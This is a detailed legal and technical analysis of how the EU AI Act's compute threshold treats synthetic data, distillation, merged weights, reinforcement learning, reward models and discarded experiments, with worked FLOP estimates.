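Erben and colleagues would exclude all the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, whether the data is public or private. One of their arguments is that a measurement rule should not create an artificial distinction between companies that generate data themselves and companies that buy it. The Commission's rule formally treats the two alike, but a company that generates its own data has exact records, while a buyer without them can choose among a wide range of plausible assumptions. Excluding the compute would remove the buyer's advantage, but a standard assumption for buyers would also remove it while keeping the compute in the total.

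They argue that the same training sample can take very different amounts of compute to produce, depending on how many answers the developer rejects. One developer might generate 10 answers and keep the best, while another generates 100 and keeps only the best, so no fixed amount of compute per sample could be right for both. This is a serious problem for an auditor who has only the finished dataset, but a much smaller one for the developer that ran the generator, because the developer can add up all the tokens generated without knowing how much compute any particular sample took.

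They also cite UltraFeedback, a dataset of graded answers from 17 models. Many of those models are closed, and their owners have not disclosed the compute involved. Tracing every contribution would be impractical, but for a dataset of this kind a rough upper limit would be enough, because the amounts are so small. AllenAI used a method based on UltraFeedback for Tülu 405B, and the generous estimate above puts the compute for writing the answers at a few thousandths of a percent of the total. UltraFeedback is also public, so a developer that downloads it does not have to count the compute used to generate it.

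The experts regard synthetic data as a form of algorithmic efficiency, like other improvements in data quality. Better data lets a developer reach a given level of capability with less training compute. They think regulators should respond by adjusting the threshold over time and using their power to designate capable models that fall below it. This would keep the count simple, but a lower threshold would apply to every developer, including those that use little synthetic data. The experts also recommended raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP because they thought the current one covered too many models, so on balance their proposals would have left more users of synthetic data outside the rules.

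Recital 111 gives the Commission the stronger legal position, but the argument from capability is less clear. Synthetic data can make models more capable. In research on school mathematics cited by Erben and colleagues, fine-tuning on synthetic problems brought models with 125 million parameters to 63% on the GSM8K test, close to the 68% scored by a model ten times their size.

But the compute spent generating the data is a poor measure of that effect. A small model improves because its generator is already good at mathematics, and the generator acquired most of that ability during its own training, which the Commission leaves out. DeepSeek's 800,000 samples turned a small mathematics model into a reasoning model, yet generating them added less than a thousandth to its total compute on the published estimate. Paragraph 120 therefore captures bulk generation of pre-training text reasonably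 well, but small, carefully chosen datasets add little to the count even though they can add a great deal of capability per token.

### What providers must disclose

Since August 2025, companies releasing new general-purpose models in the EU, including open-source models, have had to publish a summary of each model's training content. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the summary confirms that providers must use the Commission's template and that failing to publish a summary can bring the same fines as other breaches of the rules on general-purpose models.

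The template has a section for synthetic data that the provider generated or commissioned to train directly on another model's output. The provider must state whether the data is text, images, video or audio, and name any generator that is on the market as a general-purpose model. For other generators, including its own unreleased models, it must give some information about the model. This includes a general description of the generator's training data where that is known and needed to protect people's rights or to stop providers evading the rest of the form. Without that description, a company could train one model on copyrighted books, use it to generate text for a second model, and list only synthetic data for the second.

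| Type of synthetic data | Does generating it count toward 10^25? | What the public summary contains |
|---|---|---|
| Generated by the provider or on its behalf, and private | Yes, including discarded samples | Type of data and the generator's name, or a description if it is not on the market |
| Generated and published by the provider | No, on the plain wording | The same |
| Private dataset obtained from another company | Yes, by estimate | The dataset's name if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
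| Public dataset compiled by someone else | No | Name and link if the dataset is large, otherwise a general description |
| Web pages the provider collected | No | A description of the sources and a list of the main websites |

When a provider has generated and published a dataset, it names the generator in its public summary but may leave the compute used to generate the dataset out of its count. The rationale is that such data may be indistinguishable from other public data.

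The summary does not contain enough information for an outsider to calculate the compute used to generate synthetic data. Under an early-2025 draft, providers would have had to give the overall size of their synthetic datasets as well as the name of the model, according to Jones Day's *European Commission's AI Code of Practice and Training Data Template* (2025), a law firm's account of that draft. Anyone could then have calculated the minimum compute used, provided the model's parameter count was published. In the final version, providers give only the combined size of all their training data, in three very broad ranges. For text, the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The European Commission says it wanted to protect trade secrets, including the exact mix of data sources.

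The template also leaves out AI models that clean or enrich existing data, for example by captioning images, but the guidelines have no matching exemption. If a developer has a model write captions for a billion private images and then trains a new model on them, the captions contribute to what the new model can do, so the general rule seems to require counting the forward passes that produced them. The public summary would not list the captions as synthetic data.

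Even so, the AI Office can use the summary to look for missing generation compute. If a provider names a large generator but reports a total that matches 6 × N × D for its own training run, it has probably left that compute out. The Office can then use its powers to request the number of tokens generated, including those discarded.

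## Why is a parent model's training left out when a base model's is counted?

A developer that trains a model on another model's private output has to count the forward passes that produced that output. Training the other model usually took far more compute, and whether the developer must count it depends on whether it used the model's outputs or its weights. The European Commission's guidelines let providers leave out "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation" (paragraph 122), but a provider that starts from another model's weights, or merges or averages them, must count the compute used to train them (paragraph 121).

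### How a student learns from a parent

A language model's forward pass ends in a list of probabilities, one for every token in its vocabulary. In ordinary training, the target is the token that actually came next, which gets a probability of 1 while every other token gets 0. In distillation on full output probabilities, the parent's probabilities become the target:

1. The parent reads a passage and gives its probabilities for the next token at each position.
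2. The student reads the same passage and gives its own probabilities.
3. Software measures how far apart the two lists are.
4. A backward pass adjusts the student's parameters to bring its list closer to the parent's. The parent does not change.

The usual measure in step 3 is cross-entropy. If p(v) is the parent's probability for token v and q(v) is the student's, then:

error = −Σ p(v) × log q(v)

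The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and the error is smallest when the two lists match.

Suppose a training text contains "the soup was too hot", and the vocabulary has only three possible endings. The parent gives "hot" 60%, "salty" 30% and "cold" 10%, while the student gives them 50%, 20% and 30%. Ordinary training raises the student's probability for "hot" and lowers the other two, even though "salty" is also a good ending. Distillation adjusts each probability according to the gap between the parent's and the student's, so a single example teaches the student something about every word. Here it raises "hot" and "salty" and lowers only "cold".

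In distillation on text alone, the parent writes passages and the student trains on them like any other text. The student gets one word at each position instead of the full list. The parent would finish the soup sentence with "hot" about six times in ten and with "salty" about three, so the student could still learn the same proportions, but only from many samples.

Text is much easier to store and sell than probabilities. A list of 100,000 probabilities at two bytes each takes 200 kilobytes, so full lists for 10 trillion tokens would fill 2 million terabytes. A developer that wants probabilities therefore tends to run the parent during training or keep only those of the most likely tokens. It also needs closer access to the parent than most online services give. Erben and colleagues list distillation as an unsolved accounting problem, separate from synthetic data, partly because it uses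 this direct access.

Both methods take similar amounts of compute. For a student with N active parameters, a parent with P active parameters and D tokens:

distillation compute ≈ (6 × N + 2 × P) × D

The first term covers the student's training and the second covers the parent's forward passes. If the parent supplies only text, this assumes the developer keeps all of it. In another variant, the student writes the text and the parent supplies probabilities for it, which adds 2 × N × D for the student's writing.

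### One parent, four totals

The table compares four ways to make a model with 100 billion parameters using Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. In each case, the developer trains the new model on 5 trillion tokens. In the top row, the developer removes parts of Llama's network and continues training the rest on human-written text.

| What the developer takes from Llama | Llama's training | Llama's forward passes | New model's training | Total |
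|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of its weights | 3.8 × 10^25 | None | 3 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| Its output probabilities | Left out | 4.1 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | 7.1 × 10^24 |
| Text it wrote, kept private | Left out | 4.1 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | 7.1 × 10^24 |
| Text it wrote, publicly accessible | Left out | Left out | 3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 |

The highest total is about 14 times the lowest, and only the model in the top row exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Yet all four models benefit from Llama's training, and the totals don't measure how much ability each one gained.

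The top row is also based on the assumption that all of a model's training compute counts even if only part of its weights are reused. The Commission refers to the compute used to train the weights, which could mean only the share for the weights the developer kept. That share would be about a quarter here, or 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, making the total about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Counting all of it seems better, because Llama's weights were trained together and the developer would normally keep the most useful ones.

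Developers can also combine the methods by cutting down a model and then using the original as the parent. If they did this with Llama, Llama's training should count because the smaller model reuses its weights. The exclusion for parent models doesn't change this, because it only means that being the parent is not itself a reason to count a model's training.

### Do the parent's forward passes count?

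A parent model's forward passes count in most cases, because the exclusion covers only the compute used to train the parent. When the parent generates private text, its forward passes fall under the rule for synthetic data. When it supplies probabilities for text that people wrote, it is less clear that those probabilities are "synthetic data". They still shape the student model's weights, however, so the Commission's general rule should cover the passes that produced them.

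Counting the parent model's forward passes can put even a small student model above the threshold. Training a student with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. If Llama 3.1 405B supplies probabilities for all of those tokens, its forward passes add another 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts the student above the threshold even without counting Llama's own training.

Erben and colleagues reach the same answer when a student learns from a parent's probabilities. They would count a frozen parent's forward passes but not its training. They class this kind of distillation with processes that depend on the state of the model being trained and that other developers cannot easily reuse. The category fits poorly, because a frozen parent gives the same probabilities for a fixed text whichever student is learning from them. Their distinction is more convincing when two models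 train each other. They would then count the training of both, whereas the Commission's exclusion has no such exception.

Under the wording of paragraph 122, a provider could leave out the forward passes that produced a public file of a model's probabilities, as it can with public text. But the Commission's reason for exempting public text does not apply here, because nobody would mistake such a file for something a person wrote.

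The answer is also uncertain under the narrow definition, which covers only compute that contributes directly to weight updates. Training a student with 1 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10^22 FLOP, below the 10^23 mark for a general-purpose model. Running a parent with 70 billion active parameters to supply the probabilities would add 7 × 10^23 FLOP. The experts whose wording the Commission adopted count such passes as a direct contribution, which favours including them. But the Commission did not adopt the experts' examples, so a provider could reasonably argue otherwise.

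### The reasons for leaving the parent's training out

The Commission gives no reason for excluding the training of parent models. Its reason for exempting public synthetic data would not apply here, because a developer that distils a model knows which model it used. The Commission's experts offer several arguments that would support the exclusion, but most of these are about synthetic data and auxiliary models in general.

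One reason is that nobody knows how much of a parent's training compute to attribute to a student. Erben and colleagues think full disclosure by every developer would not solve this. Even if tests measured how much a particular parent had raised a student's scores, no known method would convert that gain into a number of operations. The student in the table with a total of 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP would cross the threshold if about 8% of Llama's training compute were added to its total, so a regulator would have to know whether the right share was, say, 5% or 10%.

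The best justification for treating weights differently is that a fresh copy of a model's weights can do everything the original can, so the original's full training compute describes the copy accurately. A parent's compute is a less reliable measure of a student, which may have gained nearly all of its parent's abilities or almost none. The difference shrinks when a developer reuses only some of the weights or trains them for so long that little of the original remains.

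Another reason for the exclusion, which the experts raise about closed models, is that a developer may not have the information needed to estimate the parent model's training compute. A developer that has a model's weights can at least count its parameters, and the company that released them has often stated the number of training tokens. A customer of an online service usually knows neither figure. However, this reason does not apply to a company that distils its own model, since it has the records.

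A weaker objection to counting the parent's training is that the same compute would be counted many times. If a thousand student models learned from one parent, each student's total would include all of the parent's training compute. The experts avoid a similar result for reusable data by treating it as a shared resource. But the Commission already accepts repeated counting when developers reuse weights. If a thousand developers each modify a copy of Llama, the total for every modified copy includes Llama's training compute.

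Counting a parent's training could also mean counting the training of its own parents, a problem that neither the Commission nor its experts raise. Suppose a company uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train each new model, with the previous one as its parent. If each model's count included its parent's full total, the first would count as 4 × 10^24 FLOP, the second as 8 × 10^24 and the third as 1.2 × 10^25, even if all three were the same size. Totals grow in the same way when weights are reused, but a chain of reused weights usually has one starting point, while a student may have learned from dozens of models that themselves learned from dozens more. Lawmakers could stop the chain by counting only the immediate parent, so this is a reason to limit a rule on parents, but not necessarily to reject one.

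Together, these reasons justify leaving out the training of a parent model that belongs to someone else. They are much less convincing when a company uses its own parent model, because the only reason that still applies is that the compute is hard to divide up.

### How close do students come to their parents?

The case for counting some of the parent's training is that a student can reach a given level of ability with much less compute than a model trained without a parent. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, collected measurements of the saving:

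| Technique or model | Reported result |
|---|---|
| MiniLLM, a method for distilling language models | The best students matched ordinarily trained models with 60% less compute |
| Orca, which learned from GPT-4 and ChatGPT | Used about a tenth of ChatGPT's training compute |
| MiniMA, which learned from Llama 2 7B | Used about a fiftieth of its parent's compute |
| Kickstarting, in which trained programs guide a new one as it learns a task | The new program matched one trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps, then exceeded its final performance by 42% |
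| Reincarnation, which reuses earlier programs in reinforcement learning | Took 10 to 15 times less compute to match the earlier program and 2 to 5 times less to surpass it |

From results like these, Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that a developer may need up to ten times less compute to match a parent. The evidence for language models is weaker than that figure suggests. The numbers for Orca and MiniMA show how little compute the students used but do not compare their performance with their parents'. The MiniLLM result does hold performance constant, but its 60% saving means only 2.5 times less compute. Larger savings at equal performance come from kickstarting and reincarnation, where programs learn particular tasks by reinforcement. All of this work dates from before 2025, and Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that most of the experiments were not designed to measure compute savings.

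"Adjusted compute" is the amount a developer would have needed to reach the same performance from scratch. The factor used to estimate it can determine whether a model exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. For a student whose own training took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a factor of 2.5 gives 7.5 × 10^24, which is below the threshold, and a factor of ten gives 3 × 10^25, which is three times the threshold.

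Narrow skills seem to pass to students most easily, as they did to the small mathematics model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's output. Broader ability may need a larger student. Erben and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which reasoning improved across a wider range of tests once models reached about 1.6 billion parameters. A student's size seems to limit how much ability it can gain from its parent, however capable the parent is. This is another reason not to count all of a parent's training compute toward every student.

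Pistillo and Villalobos propose two remedies that avoid dividing up the parent's compute. One would cover any student whose parent exceeds the threshold. A regulator would need to know only whether the parent exceeds it, but tiny models for single tasks would face the same duties as the most advanced ones. The other would lower the threshold for any model that uses these techniques, in proportion to the compute saved. If the techniques cut compute tenfold, the EU threshold for those models would be 10^24 FLOP. They argue that the burden would be small because fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model above 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2024.

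A lower threshold would at least exempt very small student models, but it would be hard to decide who has used distillation, since text from the open web already contains a lot of model output. Combining the two proposals would work better. The law could presume systemic risk only when a developer deliberately trains on the output of a parent above 10^25 *and* the student's own total exceeds 10^24. This would cover the student in the table that learned from Llama's probabilities, but not most small students. Adding this rule to the Commission's guidelines would probably not be enough, because it would change the threshold itself.

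### When a company distils its own model

Some student models are covered by the rules anyway, because paragraph 23 of the guidelines treats a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model. The Commission chose this approach because distillation and similar techniques make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. If a company uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model and distils it into a smaller version, both versions count as one model, which has already crossed the threshold. The company must include the smaller version in its risk assessment, even if distilling it took very little compute.

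The exclusion of a parent's training seems to conflict with this, because it applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". The phrase covers a model that acts as its own parent, for example by writing answers and then training on the best of them. A more sensible reading than the literal one is that the model's original training does not count a second time. If the company spends 5 × 10^25 FLOP on pre-training and then carries out a short round of self-distillation, the total stays at about 5 × 10^25 and does not double to 10^26. The literal reading would let the company leave out the pre-training as the training of a parent, which cannot be right because the general rule requires providers to include all compute that directly updates the model's weights.

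The count is harder to settle when two versions of a model have different weights. Suppose a company spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP training a parent and 4 × 10^24 on a student, including the parent's forward passes. If they are one model, the weight updates in both versions arguably belong in one total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold. If the exclusion applies, the parent's training is left out of the student's count and neither version reaches the threshold. The lower figures seem more likely to be correct, because the exclusion is the more specific provision and expressly covers a parent that is the same model. But if the parent has crossed the threshold by itself, the whole model already has the resulting status, and the exclusion cannot remove it.

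It is also unclear whether every student is part of the same model as its parent. The Commission says a model's lifecycle begins with a large pre-training run, and a student trained from scratch on 5 trillion tokens has had its own. In its April 2025 consultation paper, the AI Office said that another large pre-training run by the same company would create a distinct model. The July text omits that statement and lists distillation among the techniques that blur the boundary. Paragraph 23 clearly covers a short distillation that shrinks an existing model, but whether it covers a student with its own full pre-training is debatable.

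Whether the parent and student count as the same model matters most when a company keeps the parent for internal use and releases only the student. If they are the same model, the parent's status applies to the student, because the model's lifecycle starts before release. If they are separate, only the student's own compute total counts. A rival that trained an identical student from the same parent would be outside paragraph 23, which covers only development by the provider or on its behalf. Identical students could therefore be subject to different duties depending on which company made them.

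This helps to explain a mistake in a legal summary, DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). It says that the compute used to create a model above 10^23 FLOP must also be taken into account for distilled and quantised versions of that model. Quantising a model means rounding its weights to fewer digits so that it takes less computing power to run. DLA Piper concludes that smaller versions of a general-purpose model are still general-purpose models.

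This is wrong as a counting rule for distillation, because the narrow definition covers only updates to the model in question and the wider one expressly leaves out the parent's training. The conclusion is still often right, because a provider's own smaller version usually belongs to the same model under paragraph 23, and a quantised version still uses the original weights whoever makes it. It is wrong when another company distils the original into a model with new weights. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* describes the lifecycle rule more accurately, as treating a model as the same one throughout its development and use. It does not suggest that the parent's compute counts towards the student's total.

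### Merged, averaged and combined weights

Paragraph 121 also raises the question of which compute to add when a model has several sources. The Commission asks for the compute used to train the combined weights, which should mean counting each operation once. Erben and colleagues work through the common cases.

Developers often save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and average their weights to get a more reliable result. If a developer averages checkpoints saved at 2, 4 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the correct total is 6 × 10^24, because the later checkpoints include the training behind the earlier ones. Adding the three figures gives 1.2 × 10^25, which counts the earlier training more than once. The experts would count only the compute added between checkpoints.

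Other merges combine models that specialise in different subjects. These models often share a base model. The experts would count the base model's training once, then add the training that each specialist received separately. If the base model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP and three specialists each took another 1 × 10^24, the total would be 9 × 10^24. Adding the specialists' full totals would give 2.1 × 10^25 and wrongly put the merged model above the threshold.

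When merged models have no common base, their full training compute is added together, so two models trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each give a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The experts warn that this total overstates the merged model's ability, because merging brings diminishing returns and the result is unlikely to match a single model trained with that much compute. They also worry that developers might avoid merging, a useful technique, to stay below the threshold.

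A developer can also combine several trained models, largely intact, into one mixture-of-experts model. Ten such models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, would total 10^26. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest model's compute, because they expect the combination to draw on existing abilities more than it creates new ones. They acknowledge that a developer could hide compute by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones, and they would reconsider if that happened.

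The Commission's rule leads to adding up the training compute of the combined models, rather than taking the largest figure. In April, the AI Office named mixture-of-experts models as a case in which the original models' training counts. The July text no longer mentions them, but it still covers any model built from existing weights. If the parts are copies of one base model, the sum and the maximum are close, because the base counts once either way. For example, if a developer makes eight copies of a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and trains each with another 5 × 10^23, the sum is 1.2 × 10^25 and the maximum is 8.5 × 10^24. For ten unrelated models, the sum can be up to ten times the maximum.

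Neither method measures ability well, but the sum is easier to defend as a consistent rule. The experts add up the compute of separate models when a developer merges unrelated ones into one set of weights or joins a text model to an image model. It is hard to see why a mixture that keeps all its parts should have a lower total than a merge that blends them.

Paragraph 121 does not apply when a company combines models without combining their weights, because this creates no new set of weights. For example, the company might use a program to send each question to the most suitable of several separate models. The experts would not add the totals in that case either.

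The paragraph does cover model expansion, in which a developer copies a small model's weights into part of a larger network and trains the whole network. The small model's training then counts. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this technique reduces training compute by 20% to 76%. Even a 20% reduction would bring a model that takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train from scratch down to 9.6 × 10^24. Counting the small model's training adds back only part of that difference.

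### When another company modifies a model

If the compute used to train reused weights counts toward the new model, anyone who fine-tunes a copy of Llama 3.1 405B has a model above the EU's threshold. Without a further rule, thousands of small developers might take on duties meant for the largest companies. The Commission therefore treats responsibility for a model separately from the compute used to train it. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The one-third test is the indicative measure of such a change, and DeepSeek's fine-tuning fell far short of it.

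For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. When a modification updates all the weights, its compute and the original training compute are both roughly 6 × N × D, with the same parameter count N. The company therefore exceeds the one-third threshold if it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did, which for Llama is about 5 trillion tokens. The Commission expects few modifications to reach this level at present.

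The AI Office's April draft instead proposed fixed limits of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for the basic duties and 3 × 10^24 for those on systemic risk. At the higher limit, a company could have trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens, but one with 405 billion on only 1.2 trillion. The Commission switched to a relative test so that the same amount of new data would have a similar effect on models of different sizes. As a side effect, the limit rises with the amount of data used to train the original model. A company could train a model on nearly 12 trillion more tokens without becoming its provider if the model was originally trained on 36 trillion.

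A threshold of one third may also be too high to catch every important change. DLA Piper reports seeing institutions quickly alter what open models could do by fine-tuning them on modest amounts of data, using far less than a third of the original compute. It advises companies that a significant change could occur well below that threshold.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a lower figure, 15%, for the related question of when fine-tuning should count towards a compute threshold. In the scaling law they use, prediction error is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15. The smallest improvement they consider statistically reliable is 2%, which requires 0.98^(−1/0.15), or 1.144, times the original compute. They round the extra 14.4% up to 15%. By the same formula, an extra third reduces the error by about 4%, twice that minimum. But the formula describes more training of the same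 general kind. Fine-tuning on carefully chosen data can change a particular skill far more than the average error suggests, so no fixed fraction will identify every significant modification.

The July text also leaves a gap that the April draft had closed. Suppose a company takes a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP of training. The modified model's total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, but the modification is only 22% of the original compute. The company therefore does not meet the indicative test for becoming a provider, and the original developer's model is below the threshold. Under the AI Office's April draft, the company would have become the provider of a model with systemic risk if it knew, or should have known, the original model's compute. The gap affects modifications of models between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, since adding a third to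 anything smaller cannot reach the threshold. The Commission could still act, because the one-third figure is only indicative and crossing the threshold is some evidence of a significant change in systemic risk.

The new provider's duties depend on whether the original model had systemic risk. If it did not, the provider's documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary need to cover only the modification. If it did, the modified model also has systemic risk, and the provider must notify the Commission and take on the full set of safety duties.

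A company that distils another firm's model into new weights is the provider of its own model, which has its own training compute total. The one-third test does not apply because the company has not modified the other firm's model.

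## What happens to reinforcement learning, reward models, evaluations and failed experiments?

In distillation, a student learns from another model's output. In reinforcement learning, a model learns mainly from its own. Training repeats a loop:

1. The model writes several attempts at a problem.
2. A program or another model scores them.
3. Software updates the weights so that attempts like the better ones become more likely.
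4. The updated model writes the next attempts.

Only the third step changes the weights, but the compute used to generate the attempts should still count toward the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold. The European Commission's general rule covers all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, and the model needs the attempts to learn. The attempts are also private text that a model generated for training, so their compute should count under the rule on synthetic data too. Low-scoring attempts count along with high-scoring ones.

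The Commission's outside experts would count the attempts for a different reason. The attempts depend on the current state of the model in training. Erben and colleagues give reinforcement learning loops as an example, though they add that developers have disclosed too little about reasoning training for definitive guidance. Their reason is a little weaker when the training software lets the model keep writing during updates, because some attempts then come from a slightly older version of the model. Under the Commission's rule, it makes no difference which version wrote an attempt.

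In reinforcement learning, generating a token and training on it takes eight operations per parameter. Running the token through a frozen reference copy of the model adds two more, for a total of ten. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) treats this extra pass as optional.

Some attempts don't update the model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. If all of them succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from them. These attempts should still count, since nobody can tell beforehand which problems will be useful. If they make up half of the tokens generated, the total rises from eight to ten operations per parameter for each token the model learns from.

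AlphaGo Zero is the extreme case, because its search for good moves took about 540 times as much compute as its training updates. If a language model had the same ratio and its updates took 2 × 10^22 FLOP, the total would be about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. If only the updates counted, the model would fall below even the 10^23 mark for a general-purpose model.

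It is less clear whether attempts count under the narrow definition for models without systemic risk. The experts behind its wording used it to include reinforcement learning. But attempts are a kind of synthetic data, which the Commission mentions only in connection with the cumulative total. At eight operations per parameter, leaving attempts out would reduce the compute counted for this stage by a quarter.

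### How much compute does reinforcement learning take?

Published figures for reinforcement learning range from less than 1% of a model's training compute to possibly more than half, partly because developers measure it in different units. Some of the most detailed records are for Olmo 3, AllenAI's family of open models. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the chip time for each stage. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, reinforcement learning took 95,900 GPU-hours, about 8% of the total for the final training runs behind that model.

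Reinforcement learning's share of operations was much smaller. The model trained on about 18.7 billion tokens of attempts, which comes to 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP at eight operations per parameter per token. Pre-training on 6 trillion tokens took about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so reinforcement learning added roughly 0.4%. The true figure is somewhat higher, because this estimate leaves out any discarded attempts and the extra attention computation for answers that averaged over 10,000 tokens.

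The two shares differ by a factor of almost 20 because the chips were idle for much of this stage. The chips that updated the weights spent about 75% of the time waiting for new attempts. A provider that converted these GPU-hours into operations using the speed of its pre-training run would greatly overstate the total.

Some commercial developers have gone much further than AllenAI. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that the company scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold for this coding model and used more compute on post-training than had gone into pre-training the base model. The later Composer 2.5 is built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor attributes 85% of the compute to "additional training and RL", without separating the two. If the remaining 15% is Kimi's original training, Cursor added more than five times as much compute as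 Moonshot had used, far above the one-third threshold at which a company normally becomes the provider of a modified model.

The best share of compute to spend on reinforcement learning also depends on the model. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, the best share for a model with 20 million parameters rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. For the larger models in the study, more pre-training could help more than spending the same compute on reinforcement learning.

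At the shares Cursor reports, counting attempts can put a model over the threshold. Suppose a developer spends 4 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training and 7 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning, at eight operations per parameter. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. Leaving out the attempts lowers it to about 9.3 × 10^24, which is under.

### Small runs with large effects

Including preference tuning barely changes the total compute count for Tülu 405B. Training the model on pairs of better and worse answers took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with about 4 × 10^25 for the whole model. Yet Erben and colleagues report that the model's average test score rose from 58.2 to 61.2 after this tuning.

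The experts call that a marginal improvement overall, but they warn that such methods can greatly strengthen particular abilities, including ones relevant to systemic risk. Olmo 3 gained more, with Morrison and colleagues reporting that reinforcement learning raised its scores for following instructions by 8 to 13 points and for complex reasoning by 5 to 6 over the previous stage. A provider should include this compute, but a regulator would learn very little about the improvement from the total. The experts would let the regulator ask for details of a technique no matter how little compute it used, which seems the right remedy.

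These small amounts also weaken the case for exempting safety training. The experts oppose such an exemption because the training's effects on safety and on capability are hard to separate. A single run may reward a model for correct code and for refusing dangerous requests, and both rewards change the same weights. An exemption might still be worth having if counting the compute gave developers a reason to skimp on safety, but a run the size of Tülu's preference tuning uses about 0.005% of the EU's threshold, so a developer would gain almost nothing by skipping it.

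### Reward models and value functions

Under paragraph 122 of the Commission's guidelines, providers may leave out the compute used to train reward models and value functions. Developers often train reward models on examples of answers that people preferred. A value function predicts an attempt's final score from the part written so far, which helps identify the steps that improved the result.

On the natural reading of the rules, the compute spent running reward models counts toward the training total. When a reward model scores an attempt, its forward pass shapes the update, so the general rule should cover it. The experts likewise count the forward passes of a frozen preference model. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) notes in its cost estimates for reinforcement learning that the cost of scoring is negligible where software can check the answers, as in mathematics.

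The exclusion has more effect on proximal policy optimisation, an older method that can involve four networks. The table shows the compute used for each token in an attempt if all four networks are the same size.

| Step | Operations per parameter | Does it count toward 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes the token | 2 | Yes |
| A frozen copy calculates its probability | 2 | Yes |
| The reward model reads it | 2 | Yes, under the general rule |
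| The value function makes its prediction | 2 | Yes, under the general rule |
| Software updates the model | 6 | Yes |
| Software updates the value function | 6 | No |

The Commission's count includes 14 of the 20 operations. Erben and colleagues would probably include all 20, because they count an auxiliary model's training when the auxiliary and main models learn from each other. A value function learns from the main model's attempts, and its predictions guide the main model's updates. If a developer uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and 6 × 10^24 for this kind of reinforcement learning, the Commission's count leaves out 1.8 × 10^24, which lowers the total from 1.1 × 10^25 to 9.2 × 10^24.

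The Commission does not explain this exclusion. The experts' arguments about parent models, such as missing records and the difficulty of dividing up the compute, mostly apply to reward models too. Many reward models also start as copies of large language models, so counting all the compute used to make them could add a second pre-training run to the total. None of these reasons applies to a value function that a developer trains during the run and only for that run. The experts' treatment is better for such a value function because the developer has the records and the training signal is specific to one model.

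The exclusion applies "whether or not the auxiliary model coincides with the concerned model", a phrase the Commission also uses for parent models. But it cannot sensibly cover weights that the auxiliary and concerned models share, so updates to those weights should count in full. AlphaGo Zero, for example, used one network both to suggest moves and to predict the winner, and training it for either purpose changed the final program.

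A provider's total does not show which of these choices it made. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) recommends that researchers report how they divided their compute between generating attempts, scoring them and updating the model. If providers gave the AI Office the same breakdown, it could check how they had applied the exclusions.

### Recomputed activations and evaluations

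During a forward pass, each layer produces intermediate results, called activations, that the backward pass needs. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them. Repeating the whole forward pass raises training compute from six operations per parameter to eight without improving the model. Two developers could therefore train identical models, but one could use a third more operations because it had less memory.

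Paragraph 122 removes that difference by excluding recomputation done to save memory. The formula 6 × N × D already leaves this recomputation out, but a provider that calculates compute from chip usage has to subtract it. Otherwise, a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP with full recomputation would be counted as 1.07 × 10^25.

The paragraph also excludes "purely diagnostic processes" such as evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Measuring a model does not make it more capable. The exclusion also lets a developer just below the threshold test its model as much as it likes without going over.

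However, test results often feed back into training, and then the testing is no longer purely diagnostic. If a red team has a model write a million attacks and the developer trains on the successful ones, those attacks become synthetic data. Before reinforcement learning on Olmo 3, AllenAI checked how often the model could already solve each problem and removed the problems too easy to teach it anything. This tested the model, but its purpose was to choose training data, so the general rule should cover it.

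### Experiments and discarded runs

Experiments are probably the largest exclusion. Developing Olmo 3 took 8.34 million GPU-hours, not counting data generation, and Morrison and colleagues attribute 82% of them to experiments, failed runs and other development work. For reinforcement learning, the share was over 90%. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at three companies. Final training runs made up 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax.

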